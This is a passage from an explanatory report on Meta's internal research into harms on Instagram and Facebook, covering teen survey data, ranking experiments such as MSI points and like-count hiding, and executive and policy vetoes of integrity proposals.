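Executives barely hinted at this research in public. At a congressional hearing in March 2021, Zuckerberg said the research he had seen suggested that keeping in touch with others through social apps could be good for people's mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Two senators asked for the internal research in August and received a six-page letter that included none of it. Mosseri may have been right about the average effect, on which outside studies disagreed. But top executives had reviewed the Instagram research, and a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg had cited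 it, so they knew that many girls said the app hurt them and left this out of their public statements.

Facebook had published some work on the subject. Burke, Cheng and de Gant, in *Social Comparison and Facebook*, surveyed 38,000 people in 18 countries and found that those who compared themselves with others more often also spent more time on the site. That paper was about Facebook, but the senators were asking about young people on all the company's platforms.

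### The 2021 survey of bad experiences

An essay in the World Happiness Report (2026) defines social media as safe for adolescents only if ordinary use does not substantially raise their risk of mental health problems or regularly expose them to serious direct harms. Self-reports are much better evidence about direct harms than about effects on mental health, because a 14-year-old knows whether a stranger sent her a sexual message last week but may not know how Instagram has affected her mood over two years.

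Instagram surveyed its users about bad experiences on the platform between 27 June and 8 July 2021. The survey was called BEEF, after the company's Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework. People associate it with Arturo Béjar, who had led online safety work at the company and later testified to Congress. Almost 240,000 users took part, according to *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Instagram's own slides about the survey became public in January 2024 as an exhibit in a lawsuit.

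Instagram compiled 22 questions, such as "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?", and asked each person five of them, chosen at random. The possible answers were yes in the last seven days, yes but longer ago, and no. Across all ages, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week, 6.7% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to, and 19.2% had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts. Among 13- to 15-year-olds, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves, while 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys had been the targets of bullying.

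The share who reported at least one of their five issues was 51.6% overall. By age it was:

- 13 to 15: 54.1%
- 16 to 17: 57.3%
- 18 to 21: 55.7%
- 45 and over: 31.2%

CCDH presents these figures as the shares of people who experienced at least one harm. That overstates what the survey found, because the 22 issues included seeing too many advertisements, having trouble posting a photo, and the app crashing. But nobody answered more than five questions, so the share who had experienced at least one of the 22 issues must have been higher than these figures. The rates for single issues are easier to interpret. The age figures cover only the 67.5% of respondents who reached the last question.

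The survey's figures are much higher than the ones Meta published. In the survey, 25.3% of Instagram users said they had witnessed hate in the past week. Soon afterwards, an executive announced that the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook was 0.05%. The two figures cover different apps, and users' idea of hate was surely broader than the company's written rules. But the gap could be this large even with the same app and definition, because prevalence is a share of views and the survey counted people. If each user sees 2,000 posts a week, a prevalence of 0.05% means that one of those posts, on average, is hate speech. If hate speech is spread randomly across users' feeds, about 63% of users will see at least one such post that week. Prevalence is useful for tracking how well moderation works, but it is a poor guide to how many people encounter the problem.

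The survey also included an experiment, which has received much less attention than the rates. Instagram withheld its well-being teams' changes from one group of users for the first half of 2021, and the researchers compared that group with everyone else. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point. Users who got the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting, but more worry about how Instagram used their data. The researchers found no significant difference on the other issues, which were most of those the teams had been working on. The changes may still have helped with these issues, but by too little to detect.

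### Hidden like counts and other changes

The 2019 Deep Dive suggested letting users tailor their feeds and opt out of upsetting categories of advertisement, and giving them better tools for limiting time on the app. By early 2021, the researchers had also identified particular kinds of post that made people feel worse. In the survey matched to activity logs, these were fashion posts, selfies, posts with high like counts and celebrity posts in the main feed. The researchers proposed showing fewer celebrity posts about fashion, beauty and relationships and more posts from close friends, and promoting "fun" filters over ones that beautify the face. Euronews (2021) reported that they also suggested "realness campaigns" with celebrities. A Facebook spokesperson replied that the celebrities in question were among the accounts most often seen by people with high and low levels of negative comparison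 alike.

Some colleagues thought the proposals missed the point of the product. Referring to celebrities' perfect lives, one employee wrote, "Isn't that what IG is mostly about?" A former researcher told the Journal that researchers were "standing directly between people and their bonuses."

The company did launch some of the milder ideas. Its annotations list a control for sensitive content in Explore, the page of recommended posts, along with opt-outs for some advertising topics and a way to report posts about eating disorders. In *Using research to improve your experience*, Instagram's first response to the Journal, the company said it was also exploring prompts for people who dwelt on posts linked to negative comparison. After the backlash, it paused work on a version of Instagram for children, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health*.

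The best-tested idea was Project Daisy, which hid the number of likes on other people's posts but let users still see the number on their own. Instagram tested it on 12% of its monthly users worldwide for six weeks from November 2019. It is one of the few cases where both sides of the data scientist's trade-off between engagement and harm were measured. Revenue fell by 1.0%, with a margin of error of 0.9 points, and users as a whole opened the app less and spent less time on it. People also cared less about likes and compared their counts with other people's less often, and negative social comparison fell by about 2%. But overall measures of well-being did not change, according to a slide for Zuckerberg.

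The benefit and the drawback were both small, and the researchers recommended a launch on Instagram only tentatively, calling it "a judgment call". They advised against one on Facebook, where a test in Australia had shown similar results for teenagers but little benefit for older users, who made up most of the audience. The Instagram launch, due on 3 March 2020, did not happen. A later document set out the option of blocking it because Daisy had missed commercial targets, including revenue.

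Instagram released Daisy in May 2021 as a setting that users had to switch on. It explained that hiding the counts was "beneficial for some, and annoying to others". Executives had argued internally that the press and parents would take a launch as a sign that Instagram cared about its users. The result of the 2019 test can't be applied to this version, because the test hid the counts by default, while teenagers now had to know about the setting and want to use it. Mosseri acknowledged at the time that the feature did little to change how people felt.

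## Ranking experiments and the launch decisions that followed

Facebook tested changes to News Feed much as Instagram tested hidden like counts. Engineers gave a change to a random share of users and compared them with a control group that didn't get it. Because users were assigned by chance, any difference too large to be luck must have come from the change. These tests are therefore better evidence of cause and effect than counts of extremist groups or surveys of teenagers. They also measured harm and engagement together, so executives could see roughly how much engagement a safer feed would lose before deciding whether to launch it.

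### How a ranking test worked

One internal plan, Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, came from a team working on violence in countries at high risk of unrest. The team wanted to know which of three changes would do most to reduce inflammatory posts in a crisis. For a month it would set aside 4% of users in most of the highest-risk countries outside the United States. It kept 1% as a control group and split the other 3% between the changes:

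- a speed limit on posts that were moving quickly down a chain of reshares, in which each person passes on what a friend has passed on
- a demotion for posts at least two reshares away from their author
- the removal from ranking of a prediction about how far people would go on sharing a post

None of these required software to identify what a post was about. The team liked that because fact-checkers and classifiers had gaps in many of these countries, and because it thought a general limit on virality would be easier to defend than judgements about individual posts. The team planned to compare the groups on inflammatory content, misinformation, "essential" content, MSI and sessions.

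Facebook could measure such a change's effect on usage more precisely than its effect on harm. Its software logged every session, so a test on a few million people could detect a very small fall in usage. The measures of harm were rougher because they depended on human reviewers or on the same patchy classifiers.

A small test can also understate what a change would do if everybody had it. As a made-up example, suppose a new ranking makes each person 20% less likely to see a given reshare. A post that has to pass through three people's feeds in turn would reach the third person about half as often if all three had the new ranking (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In a test on 1% of users, usually only the third person has it, so the test would show a fall of only 20%. Comments and shares would also fall further at full scale, so it is hard to say which side of the trade-off a small test understates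 more.

### The points system of 2018

Most of the disputes over ranking go back to the MSI points that Facebook introduced in January 2018. Metz reported in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, for CNN Business, that staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. To predict how much each kind of feedback would encourage people to post again, they used experiments in which Facebook had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. The weights therefore reflected partly what users valued and partly what kept them posting.

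The main points were:

- a like: 1
- a reaction, such as the love or angry emoji, or a reshare with no added text: 5
- a "significant" comment, message or reshare: 30

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words, so an insult of that length would have qualified. Facebook then adjusted the points for how close the two people were, multiplying by 0.5 if they were members of the same group and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

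Two invented posts show the effect:

| | Holiday photograph | Argument over closing a school |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 300 (300 points) | 20 (20 points) |
| Love or angry reactions | 20 (100 points) | 40 (200 points) |
| Significant comments | 5 (150 points) | 60 (1,800 points) |
| Plain reshares | 0 | 10 (50 points) |
| Total | 550 | 2,070 |

The photograph pleased about 300 people, yet the argument gets nearly four times as many points. The argument's sixty comments might come from only a dozen people who keep answering one another. Even if they were all strangers to one another, so that the discount for strangers applied, and the photograph's points all counted in full, the argument would still score higher, 621 to 550.

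Facebook used the points to measure how well News Feed as a whole was doing, and built the ranking models to raise the total. If a model applied the points directly to a single viewer, a one-in-thirty chance of a significant comment would count as much as a guaranteed like. Jenna Burrell of Data & Society, a research institute, pointed out to Metz that the internal document didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The formula could count the words in a comment but couldn't distinguish condolences from insults.

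### Aims and effects

In public, Facebook presented the change as a benefit to users. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) promised users more opportunities to interact with people they cared about. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passive viewing, notably of video, was worse for well-being than contact with other people. He said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to go down.

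Staff also discussed a motive that the company publicised much less, the fear that users might eventually leave altogether. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years, according to memos seen by Hagey and Horwitz. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that professional video had crowded out posts by ordinary people. In a training video, an employee cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the likelihood that people would leave an app that was bad for them. The two motives are compatible, and Zuckerberg may well have believed what he said about well-being. But he described the change as a sacrifice without saying that it was also meant to halt a decline.

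The change was fairly effective at halting the decline. In tests from August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, while time on the platform fell. According to a November 2019 research note that Metz cites, MSI increased daily users, revenue and time spent looking at News Feed. The two findings about time spent could both be right, because time on News Feed can rise while time on the whole platform falls.

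Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many felt that their feeds had got worse. According to one memo, people found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, and those posts were more trustworthy. Hagey and Horwitz report that the heavy emphasis on comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals had trouble finding an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

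Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018 from the previous six months. Anger evidently wasn't enough to protect a publisher, because Breitbart, a combative right-wing site, lost 46% over the same period. But in November a Facebook researcher checked part of the complaint and found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments. The same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. This was a correlation, and a provocative headline could have produced both the comments and the clicks. Still, a publisher deciding what to write next would have had the same data. The researcher concluded that the financial incentives Facebook created did not appear "aligned with our mission".

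Political parties made similar complaints in 2019, and data scientists passed the warnings on to colleagues in several memos. The company seems to have responded faster to a loss of users than to these warnings. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it used a more balanced mix of MSI and recommended video. It made its first broad change in response to the concerns about false and divisive posts in 2020. One reason for the difference may be that the company could measure a fall in users without having to agree on a definition of harm.

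### Deep reshares and downstream MSI

Integrity staff concentrated on reshares because they had found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent" among them. Facebook used the term "deep reshare" for a reshared post seen by someone who neither knew nor followed the original poster. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of deep reshares, arguing that harmful content could go viral "often before we can catch it and mitigate its effects". Facebook demoted deep reshares in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and an employee commenting on the plan for the three-way test wrote that this had reduced inflammatory content there.

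The data scientists then turned to downstream MSI. When Facebook ranked Ana's post for Ben, it predicted both Ben's own response and whether people further along the chain would comment or share if the post kept spreading. If it expected them to, it moved the post up Ben's feed. So Ben could see a post partly because Facebook expected people he had never met to argue about it.

Early tests showed that reducing downstream MSI for civic and health posts also reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020, and the document list compiled by Cameron and colleagues includes a launch notice for it. But the change applied only to posts that a classifier recognised as civic or health-related, and the team planning the test in high-risk countries wrote that the civic classifier had poor coverage in many of them. The team wanted to remove downstream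 MSI from every kind of post so that the protection would not depend on the classifier.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took the broader proposal to Zuckerberg in April 2020. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad," she wrote to colleagues afterwards. He was open to testing the idea, according to her memo, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is her paraphrase, and nobody has published a definition of "material". But Stepanov was telling colleagues what they were allowed to do next, so she had good reason to report the decision accurately. Her memo is therefore some of the best evidence in the collection of how an executive responded to a finding.

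The condition was also very hard to meet. MSI counted comments and reshares, and the downstream model existed to find posts that would produce them, so removing the model was almost certain to lower MSI. Zuckerberg was therefore asking the integrity team to fix, without significantly lowering MSI, a problem that its researchers traced to the pursuit of MSI. His strong protection of MSI is also odd, because Metz reports that the ranking team had concluded in early 2019 that optimising for it was no longer an effective way to increase sessions.

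Caution may have been reasonable. Fundraisers, jokes and appeals for missing people also spread through long chains of reshares, and a change to every post would have slowed them too. But this concern does not appear in the quoted parts of the memo, and Facebook could have measured the loss with a test.

### The angry reaction

When MSI launched, an angry reaction was worth five points, the same as a love reaction. Facebook still weighted all reactions equally in December 2019, when an employee pointed out that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult. By September 2020 the company had cut the angry reaction to 1.5 points, and staff announced internally that it would fall to zero around 1 October. While deciding between zero and 0.5, they had asked the communications department which was more "externally defendable". Love and sad kept higher weights, according to Platformer's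 *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*.

Removing the angry emoji's points would have made little difference to the argument over the school, although the emoji became one of the best-known details in the Facebook Papers. The post would have lost 200 of its 2,070 points and still easily outscored the photograph, because nearly all of its score came from comments. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments and comments that users had deleted, but a five-word insult would still have counted unless someone deleted it.

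### Posts that users called bad for the world

In November 2020 a team at Facebook posted the results of a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", in which P stands for probability. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported on the experiments in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* after seeing a summary. The company had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to answer "bad" for posts with a large audience. The team trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and used it to demote them.

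The initial version strongly demoted objectionable posts. They became less visible, but people opened Facebook less often. "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the summary reads. The team then tried demoting a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in people's feeds, but neither sessions nor time spent fell, and the company approved this version.

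Roose and colleagues gave no figures for the fall in sessions or the reduction in bad posts, so outsiders can't judge whether the stronger version would have been worth launching. The label was also imprecise. A user might call an accurate report of a massacre bad for the world, so a strong demotion might have hidden important news along with the lies and abuse. But the team said it changed its approach because of the fall in sessions. Nothing in the published account suggests that an executive had to reject the stronger version. The people who built it apparently weakened it themselves, presumably because they knew what a launch required.

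### The engagement condition

Under the departing data scientist's formula, engagement − β × prevalence, a large enough reduction in harm can justify a loss of engagement. Zuckerberg's answer to Stepanov and the P(Bad for the World) experiments fit another rule better:

minimise prevalence, provided that engagement stays at about its current level

Suppose one change would halve the prevalence of harmful posts and reduce sessions by 0.5%, while another would cut prevalence by 5% and leave sessions unchanged. The data scientist's formula would favour the first change unless β was very low. Under the other rule, Facebook could launch only the second. This could happen even if Facebook cared about reducing harm, because the rule allows integrity changes only when they don't reduce sessions.

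No published document sets this rule for all of News Feed, but there are other signs of it. Instagram's plan to hide like counts by default stalled after the test missed commercial targets. According to a question in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, testified in April 2021 that Facebook had briefly tried basing teams' goals on social impact instead of engagement, then abandoned the idea. Horwitz told Pomona College Magazine that Zuckerberg was unwilling to accept fixes that reduced usage.

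Horwitz's version is a little too strong. Facebook removed downstream MSI from civic and health posts, and after the 2020 election it temporarily raised the weight of trustworthy news without knowing how that would affect time spent. The rule also doesn't explain every rejected proposal, because policy staff blocked or narrowed some for political reasons.

Facebook denied that engagement decided these questions. Joe Osborne, a spokesman, told Roose and colleagues that no News Feed change was ever "solely made because of its impact on time spent", and that the people speaking to the newspaper had no decision-making authority. His point about authority is a fair reason for caution about anonymous sources, but it doesn't affect Stepanov's memo or the team's summary of its results. The rest of the denial could also be true without contradicting either document, because the summary was about sessions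 and the memo was about MSI, and both differ from time spent. The word "solely" also leaves room for engagement to have been one of several conditions that a change had to meet.

An experiment from February 2018 is better evidence in the company's favor. A researcher almost entirely turned off ranking for 0.05% of users, or about a million people. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) first reported the results, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes the main ones. Engagement dropped significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They also saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented there. But they spent longer scrolling in search of something interesting, so they saw more advertisements and earned Facebook more money.

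Facebook would have earned more in the short run by switching ranking off for everybody, but it kept ranking, which users seemed to prefer. This counts against the idea that Facebook ranks posts purely for profit, and also against the popular idea that a feed without ranking would be better for everyone.

The test is much weaker evidence against the engagement condition. Techdirt, which emphasized the revenue result, conceded that annoyed users might leave in the long run. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that another employee wrote in May 2018 that usage "immediately drops" wherever Facebook disabled ranking. A company that gave more weight to sessions and comments than to the current month's advertising income would have made the same choice. The test also compared ranking with almost no ranking, while integrity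 staff were asking for a ranked feed with less weight on comments and reshares.

### Political posts after 2021

Facebook adopted part of their proposal in August 2021. Stepanov and Gupta (2021), in *Political Content in Feeds*, announced that the company was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share a political post, and more to how likely they were to give negative feedback on it. Stepanov had recorded Zuckerberg's refusal 16 months earlier. The Capitol riot happened between those two dates, and critics blamed Facebook for letting protesters organise on its platform. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits.

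The change was larger than it sounded. By the time it was complete, Meta had entirely stopped using predicted comments and shares to raise civic posts, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out That Content Moderation At Scale Is*. Usage fell and the company accepted the loss, so the engagement condition was not absolute. But political posts made up only about 3% of what people saw, by Stepanov and Gupta's figure, and the change did not apply to other kinds of post.

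In late 2021 Zuckerberg and the board, tired of accusations of bias and censorship, went further than anything Stepanov had proposed and told staff to demote posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. Publishers that Meta itself rated as high quality lost more views than outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, and people gave less through Facebook's fundraising tool. An internal presentation warned that most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting, and that divisiveness and misinformation were what bothered them. The share of American users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at around 60%.

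Zuckerberg ended the stronger demotion by the end of June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*. A spokeswoman said Meta had tested various approaches and settled on changes that reduced politics "while giving people the experiences they want". In July, Meta announced that it had reduced the weight of comments and shares on political posts worldwide. As with P(Bad for the World), the company had dropped a strong change and kept a weaker one, but this time the strong change had also made parts of the feed worse.

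Researchers had traced the problem to comments and reshares, which pushed up divisive posts on any subject. The broader demotion instead reduced a whole subject, including reliable reporting on it, so its failure is poor evidence against what the integrity team had asked for in 2020. The demotion does suggest that Zuckerberg would give up some engagement to avoid continued political trouble for the company.

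## How policy staff and executives reviewed integrity proposals

A proposal could also fail for political reasons. Facebook's public policy staff wanted to know how each change to News Feed would affect politicians and publishers, and they often objected that a change would hurt American conservatives most.

Integrity changes usually affected conservative posts more than liberal ones. Horwitz and Seetharaman reported that integrity staff had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left in the United States, so even demoting clickbait headlines reduced conservative posts more in total. The company had to decide whether this was a flaw in the change or just a result of who was posting the clickbait.

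The argument began before Facebook had integrity teams. In May 2016 Gizmodo reported that contractors running Facebook's trending topics list were suppressing conservative stories. An internal review did not substantiate this, but the company's reputation among conservatives suffered, and Kaplan became more involved in decisions about ranking. After the election that November, Project P (for propaganda) found dozens of pages that had spread false news. Nearly all of them operated from abroad for money, and they clearly leaned right. Kaplan said in a meeting, "We can't remove all of it because it will disproportionately affect conservatives," according to *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News. He also asked for time to write guidelines that the company could defend to its critics, a reasonable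 request because Facebook had barely begun to make rules about false news. Facebook removed a few of the worst pages and left most of the others up.

### Eat Your Veggies

Engineers and product teams had long been responsible for News Feed launches (Seetharaman, 2018, *Facebook's lonely conservative takes on a power position*). Facebook later gave policy staff a formal say through a review process that employees nicknamed "Eat Your Veggies". Several departments besides engineering had to approve each significant integrity change, and Zuckerberg decided when they could not agree. Disapproval from Kaplan's team or the communications department could be enough to end a project.

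Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the process, said that engineers accustomed to autonomy had "over-rotated a bit" after 2016 in trying to fix Facebook's perceived flaws. Conservatives had some grounds for suspicion, since Facebook employees had given $5,171 to Trump and $1.1 million to committees affiliated with Hillary Clinton. Nearly half of the Clinton money came from two executives, including Chris Cox, the main sponsor of the integrity work. Guy Rosen later gave a different reason for the process, saying that critics had faulted technology companies for failing to anticipate unintended uses of their products. A review for that purpose would mostly ask how spammers or propagandists might abuse a new feature, but in the cases that became public, the reviewers mostly asked who would lose reach.

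Benjamin Wofford, who profiled Kaplan for WIRED, told Hendrix (2022) in *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook- and the World* that Kaplan questioned engineers in the review sessions like a good prosecutor and could make almost any idea look foolish or short of some detail. Some engineers resented the nickname because they thought Facebook was the one with the unhealthy diet.

Review by policy staff and executives ended an attempt to build a classifier for "hyperpolarized" content and another to demote political clickbait more than other clickbait. The second decision is easy to defend, because clickbait about a senator is no more misleading than clickbait about a diet, and a harsher penalty for political posts would have needed a separate justification.

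### Common Ground

The Common Ground task force worked on polarisation through 2017 and much of 2018. Its data scientists found that some groups, often about hobbies, brought people from different backgrounds together constructively, while others seemed to encourage members to fight, spread falsehoods or demonise outsiders. The team decided that the problem was people vilifying their opponents, and that Facebook should not police opinions or prevent conflict. "We're explicitly not going to build products that attempt to change people's beliefs," staff wrote in 2018.

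Horwitz and Seetharaman describe the first two of these proposals, and Gizmodo, quoting an earlier Journal report, the other two:

- letting moderators move a fight, such as one about vaccines in a parenting group, into a temporary subgroup, or limit how often members posted about it
- recommending a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across
- boosting posts that people across the political spectrum had liked, shared or commented on
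- demoting "hateful" comments, meaning those that set off negative discussion

In mid-2018 the team warned that its ideas might lower engagement. It called some of them "antigrowth" and wrote that they would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". Kaplan called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". He also balked at internal research that found right-leaning users saw fewer opposing points of view than left-leaning users. Late that summer Facebook shelved the project at Zuckerberg's direction, and the team later disbanded.

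Seetharaman's sources said fear of bias claims was one reason Facebook resisted the Common Ground proposals. The team had also predicted that the proposals would reduce engagement. No published record shows how much each concern mattered, so Common Ground is not clear evidence of a political veto. Facebook has not published any test results for the proposals, and they may not have worked.

Conservatives at the company told Wofford that Common Ground was a naive project by progressive engineers, though several of its members were former students of Jonathan Haidt, a moral psychologist who often criticises the left. A progressive employee disliked the project for the opposite reason, saying it would have elevated Martin Luther King over Malcolm X. Her objection is arguably better than Kaplan's complaint about paternalism. A feed that boosts posts with support from both sides puts any unpopular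 movement at a disadvantage, including one that turns out to be right. Kaplan's complaint applied just as well to the existing feed, where Facebook had already decided that a comment should count many times as much as a like.

### Sparing Sharing

In January 2017 Cox recruited Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run the recommendation system at Netflix, to lead the integrity team for News Feed. His team found that much of the bad behaviour on the site came from a small number of hyperactive, very partisan users. Some were on Facebook for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested they were bots or people working in shifts.

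Facebook's ranking increased the influence of the most active users because it learned from total engagement. Someone who interacted with 1,500 posts counted a hundred times as much as someone who interacted with 15. Suppose that in a community of 1,000, ten people each interact with 1,500 posts and the other 990 each interact with 15. The ten produce 15,000 interactions and the rest produce 14,850, so 1% of the users supply about half of the evidence about what the community likes. In *Broken Code Quotes*, a collection of passages from his book, Horwitz compares this to a democracy where people can vote as often as they wish.

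The team proposed "Sparing Sharing", which would reduce the spread of posts that hyperactive users disproportionately favoured. The team expected the largest effects on posts popular with the far right and far left, and thought the change would also make it harder for spammers and foreign propagandists to manipulate the site. In *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook*, Barrett (2024) reports Horwitz's claim that the change improved the company's integrity measures "almost across the board", though neither writer gives figures.

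Kaplan and other executives objected. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that became super-sharers to sell cookies. He told the Journal that he did not remember mentioning the Girl Scouts but had worried about publishers who happened to have enthusiastic followings. The worry was legitimate, since a small charity with forty devoted supporters could look much like a spam network in the data. Facebook could have checked how many such publishers would lose reach, but nobody has reported that it did. According to Barrett, Kaplan also objected that the change would disproportionately affect conservative publishers and activists.

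The dispute went to Zuckerberg in late 2017. He listened for about ten minutes, then said, "Do it, but cut the weighting by 80 percent." A penalty that would have lowered a post's score by 30 percent, for example, would instead have lowered it by roughly 6 percent. Horwitz concluded that this was too little to change the platform meaningfully.

Zuckerberg also told the team not to bring him something like this again. That may have done more damage than the 80% cut, because it discouraged future proposals. Gomez Uribe left Facebook and the technology industry within the year. He told the Journal that executives' narrow focus on how integrity changes would affect American politics frustrated him. He said his proposals did hit conservatives harder in the United States, but the opposite was true in other countries.

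### The turn in 2018

Cox lost another argument that summer, over a proposal from some staff to boost high-quality publishers in News Feed. Kaplan objected that this would look like support for liberals, and that Breitbart and the Daily Caller deserved protection too. At a meeting on 9 July, Zuckerberg sided with Kaplan and put off the decision, effectively killing the plan, according to the WIRED article *Fifteen Months of Fresh Hell Inside Facebook*.

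In September managers reorganised the News Feed team and told staff that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". If people wanted to read or post hostile things about groups they disliked, Facebook would not suppress the posts unless they broke a specific rule. Horwitz and Seetharaman link the shift partly to the uproar over Cambridge Analytica. Eli Pariser, an activist who had discussed polarisation with Facebook officials, thought the scandal had persuaded the company that the press would hate it whatever it did.

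Facebook did not apply the new principle consistently. Two months later Zuckerberg published a note promising to demote "borderline" posts, which came close to breaking the rules without doing so. He included a chart showing that posts drew more engagement the closer they came to breaking the rules. The company was evidently still willing to demote posts that broke no rule, provided it could define them by how close they came to breaking one, but Sparing Sharing and Common Ground were not tied to a rule in this way.

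Cox left in March 2019 over a separate disagreement about Zuckerberg's plan to move towards private encrypted messaging. He had not won most of his arguments over integrity ranking and Common Ground, but after he left, the staff on those projects had nobody senior to take their side.

### Responsible AI

A second group was changing direction in the same month as the News Feed team. In spring 2018, chief technology officer Mike Schroepfer had asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built much of the company's machine learning, to start a team to examine how Facebook's algorithms affected society. The team, later called Responsible AI, began with five people. One of its early ideas was to hide comments that expressed extreme views unless a reader chose to see them. The team got few resources, according to *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021).

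On 29 August Trump and other Republicans stepped up their accusations that social media companies were biased against conservatives. Three weeks later, Zuckerberg met Quiñonero for the first time since the team's creation and asked how to remove bias from the models that moderated content. Bias became the team's top priority, and the team now had money and more staff. Hao argues that executives steered the team toward bias to protect the company's growth from hostile regulation. A Facebook spokesperson disputed this and said the company built the team "because it was the right thing to do".

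Bias in algorithms was a real problem, whatever the motive. Facebook was running thousands of models and had checked almost none of them for bias. The US housing department later accused the company of using race and other protected traits to decide who saw housing advertisements.

Hao also wrote that no team at Facebook had a mandate to change the recommendation systems to limit misinformation. Documents leaked later that year show this was too strong, because integrity staff had already removed downstream MSI from civic and health posts. But the company did keep a central, well-funded team of machine-learning experts away from the problem. Quiñonero told Hao that his team could not feasibly study everything. Meta split up the team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023).

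The team's most useful contribution to this dispute may be its definition of fairness. It wrote that if conservatives or liberals post more misinformation than the other side, a fair misinformation model should flag more of their posts. By Hao's account, members of Kaplan's team held that a model should not affect conservatives more than liberals.

Suppose conservative pages post 100 false stories, liberal pages post 50, and a model catches 80% on each side. It flags 80 conservative stories and 40 liberal ones, which is fair by the Responsible AI team's definition. To equalise the totals without flagging any true stories, Facebook would have to let half of the 80 conservative stories through, so the model would catch only 40% of the false stories on that side.

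A former researcher told Hao that Kaplan's team once blocked a detector for medical misinformation because it noticeably reduced the reach of anti-vaccine campaigns. According to the researcher, the team wanted the discrepancy fixed first, but a model altered in this way would have "literally no impact" on the problem. That would be true only if nearly all of the misinformation came from one side. The story comes from one anonymous source. A spokesperson for Kaplan's team denied any pattern of such behaviour, said the cases in the press were individual instances that had been mischaracterised, and would not comment on the record about retraining models.

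### Facebook's list of what it did adopt

Facebook replied to the Journal's investigation the day after it appeared in May 2020. Rosen, in *Investments to Fight Polarization*, accused the newspaper of using "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against" to suggest that the company did not care. He listed measures from the previous few years:

- ranking posts from friends and family above news, from 2018
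- reducing clickbait headlines and links to misleading or spammy posts, and improving the ranking of comments
- demoting pages and groups that repeatedly broke the rules or shared false stories, no longer recommending them, and stopping them from advertising or earning money
- labelling and demoting stories that outside fact-checkers rated false, with more than 60 partners covering over 50 languages
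- removing misinformation that could contribute to violence, physical harm or voter suppression
- expanding the automatic detection of hate speech, so that software found almost 90% of what the company removed before anyone reported it

Rosen also mentioned 35,000 people working on safety and security, the removal of billions of fake accounts, and new information about who was behind political advertisements. He wrote that some changes had come "at the expense of revenues".

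The list shows that Facebook adopted some integrity proposals, and Horwitz and Seetharaman had already reported that the company penalized publishers that repeatedly shared false news. But the first item on the list is the MSI change, which Facebook's own data scientists blamed for rewarding angry posts. The 90% figure is a share of the hate speech that Facebook removed, and its analysts estimated elsewhere that the company might act on as little as 3% to 5% of the hate speech on the site. Rosen also did not deny what the Journal had reported about Common Ground or Sparing Sharing.

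### Correct the record and hate bait

Roose and colleagues, citing people with knowledge of the discussions, described two more proposals that ran into trouble before the 2020 election. Rosen disputed both accounts.

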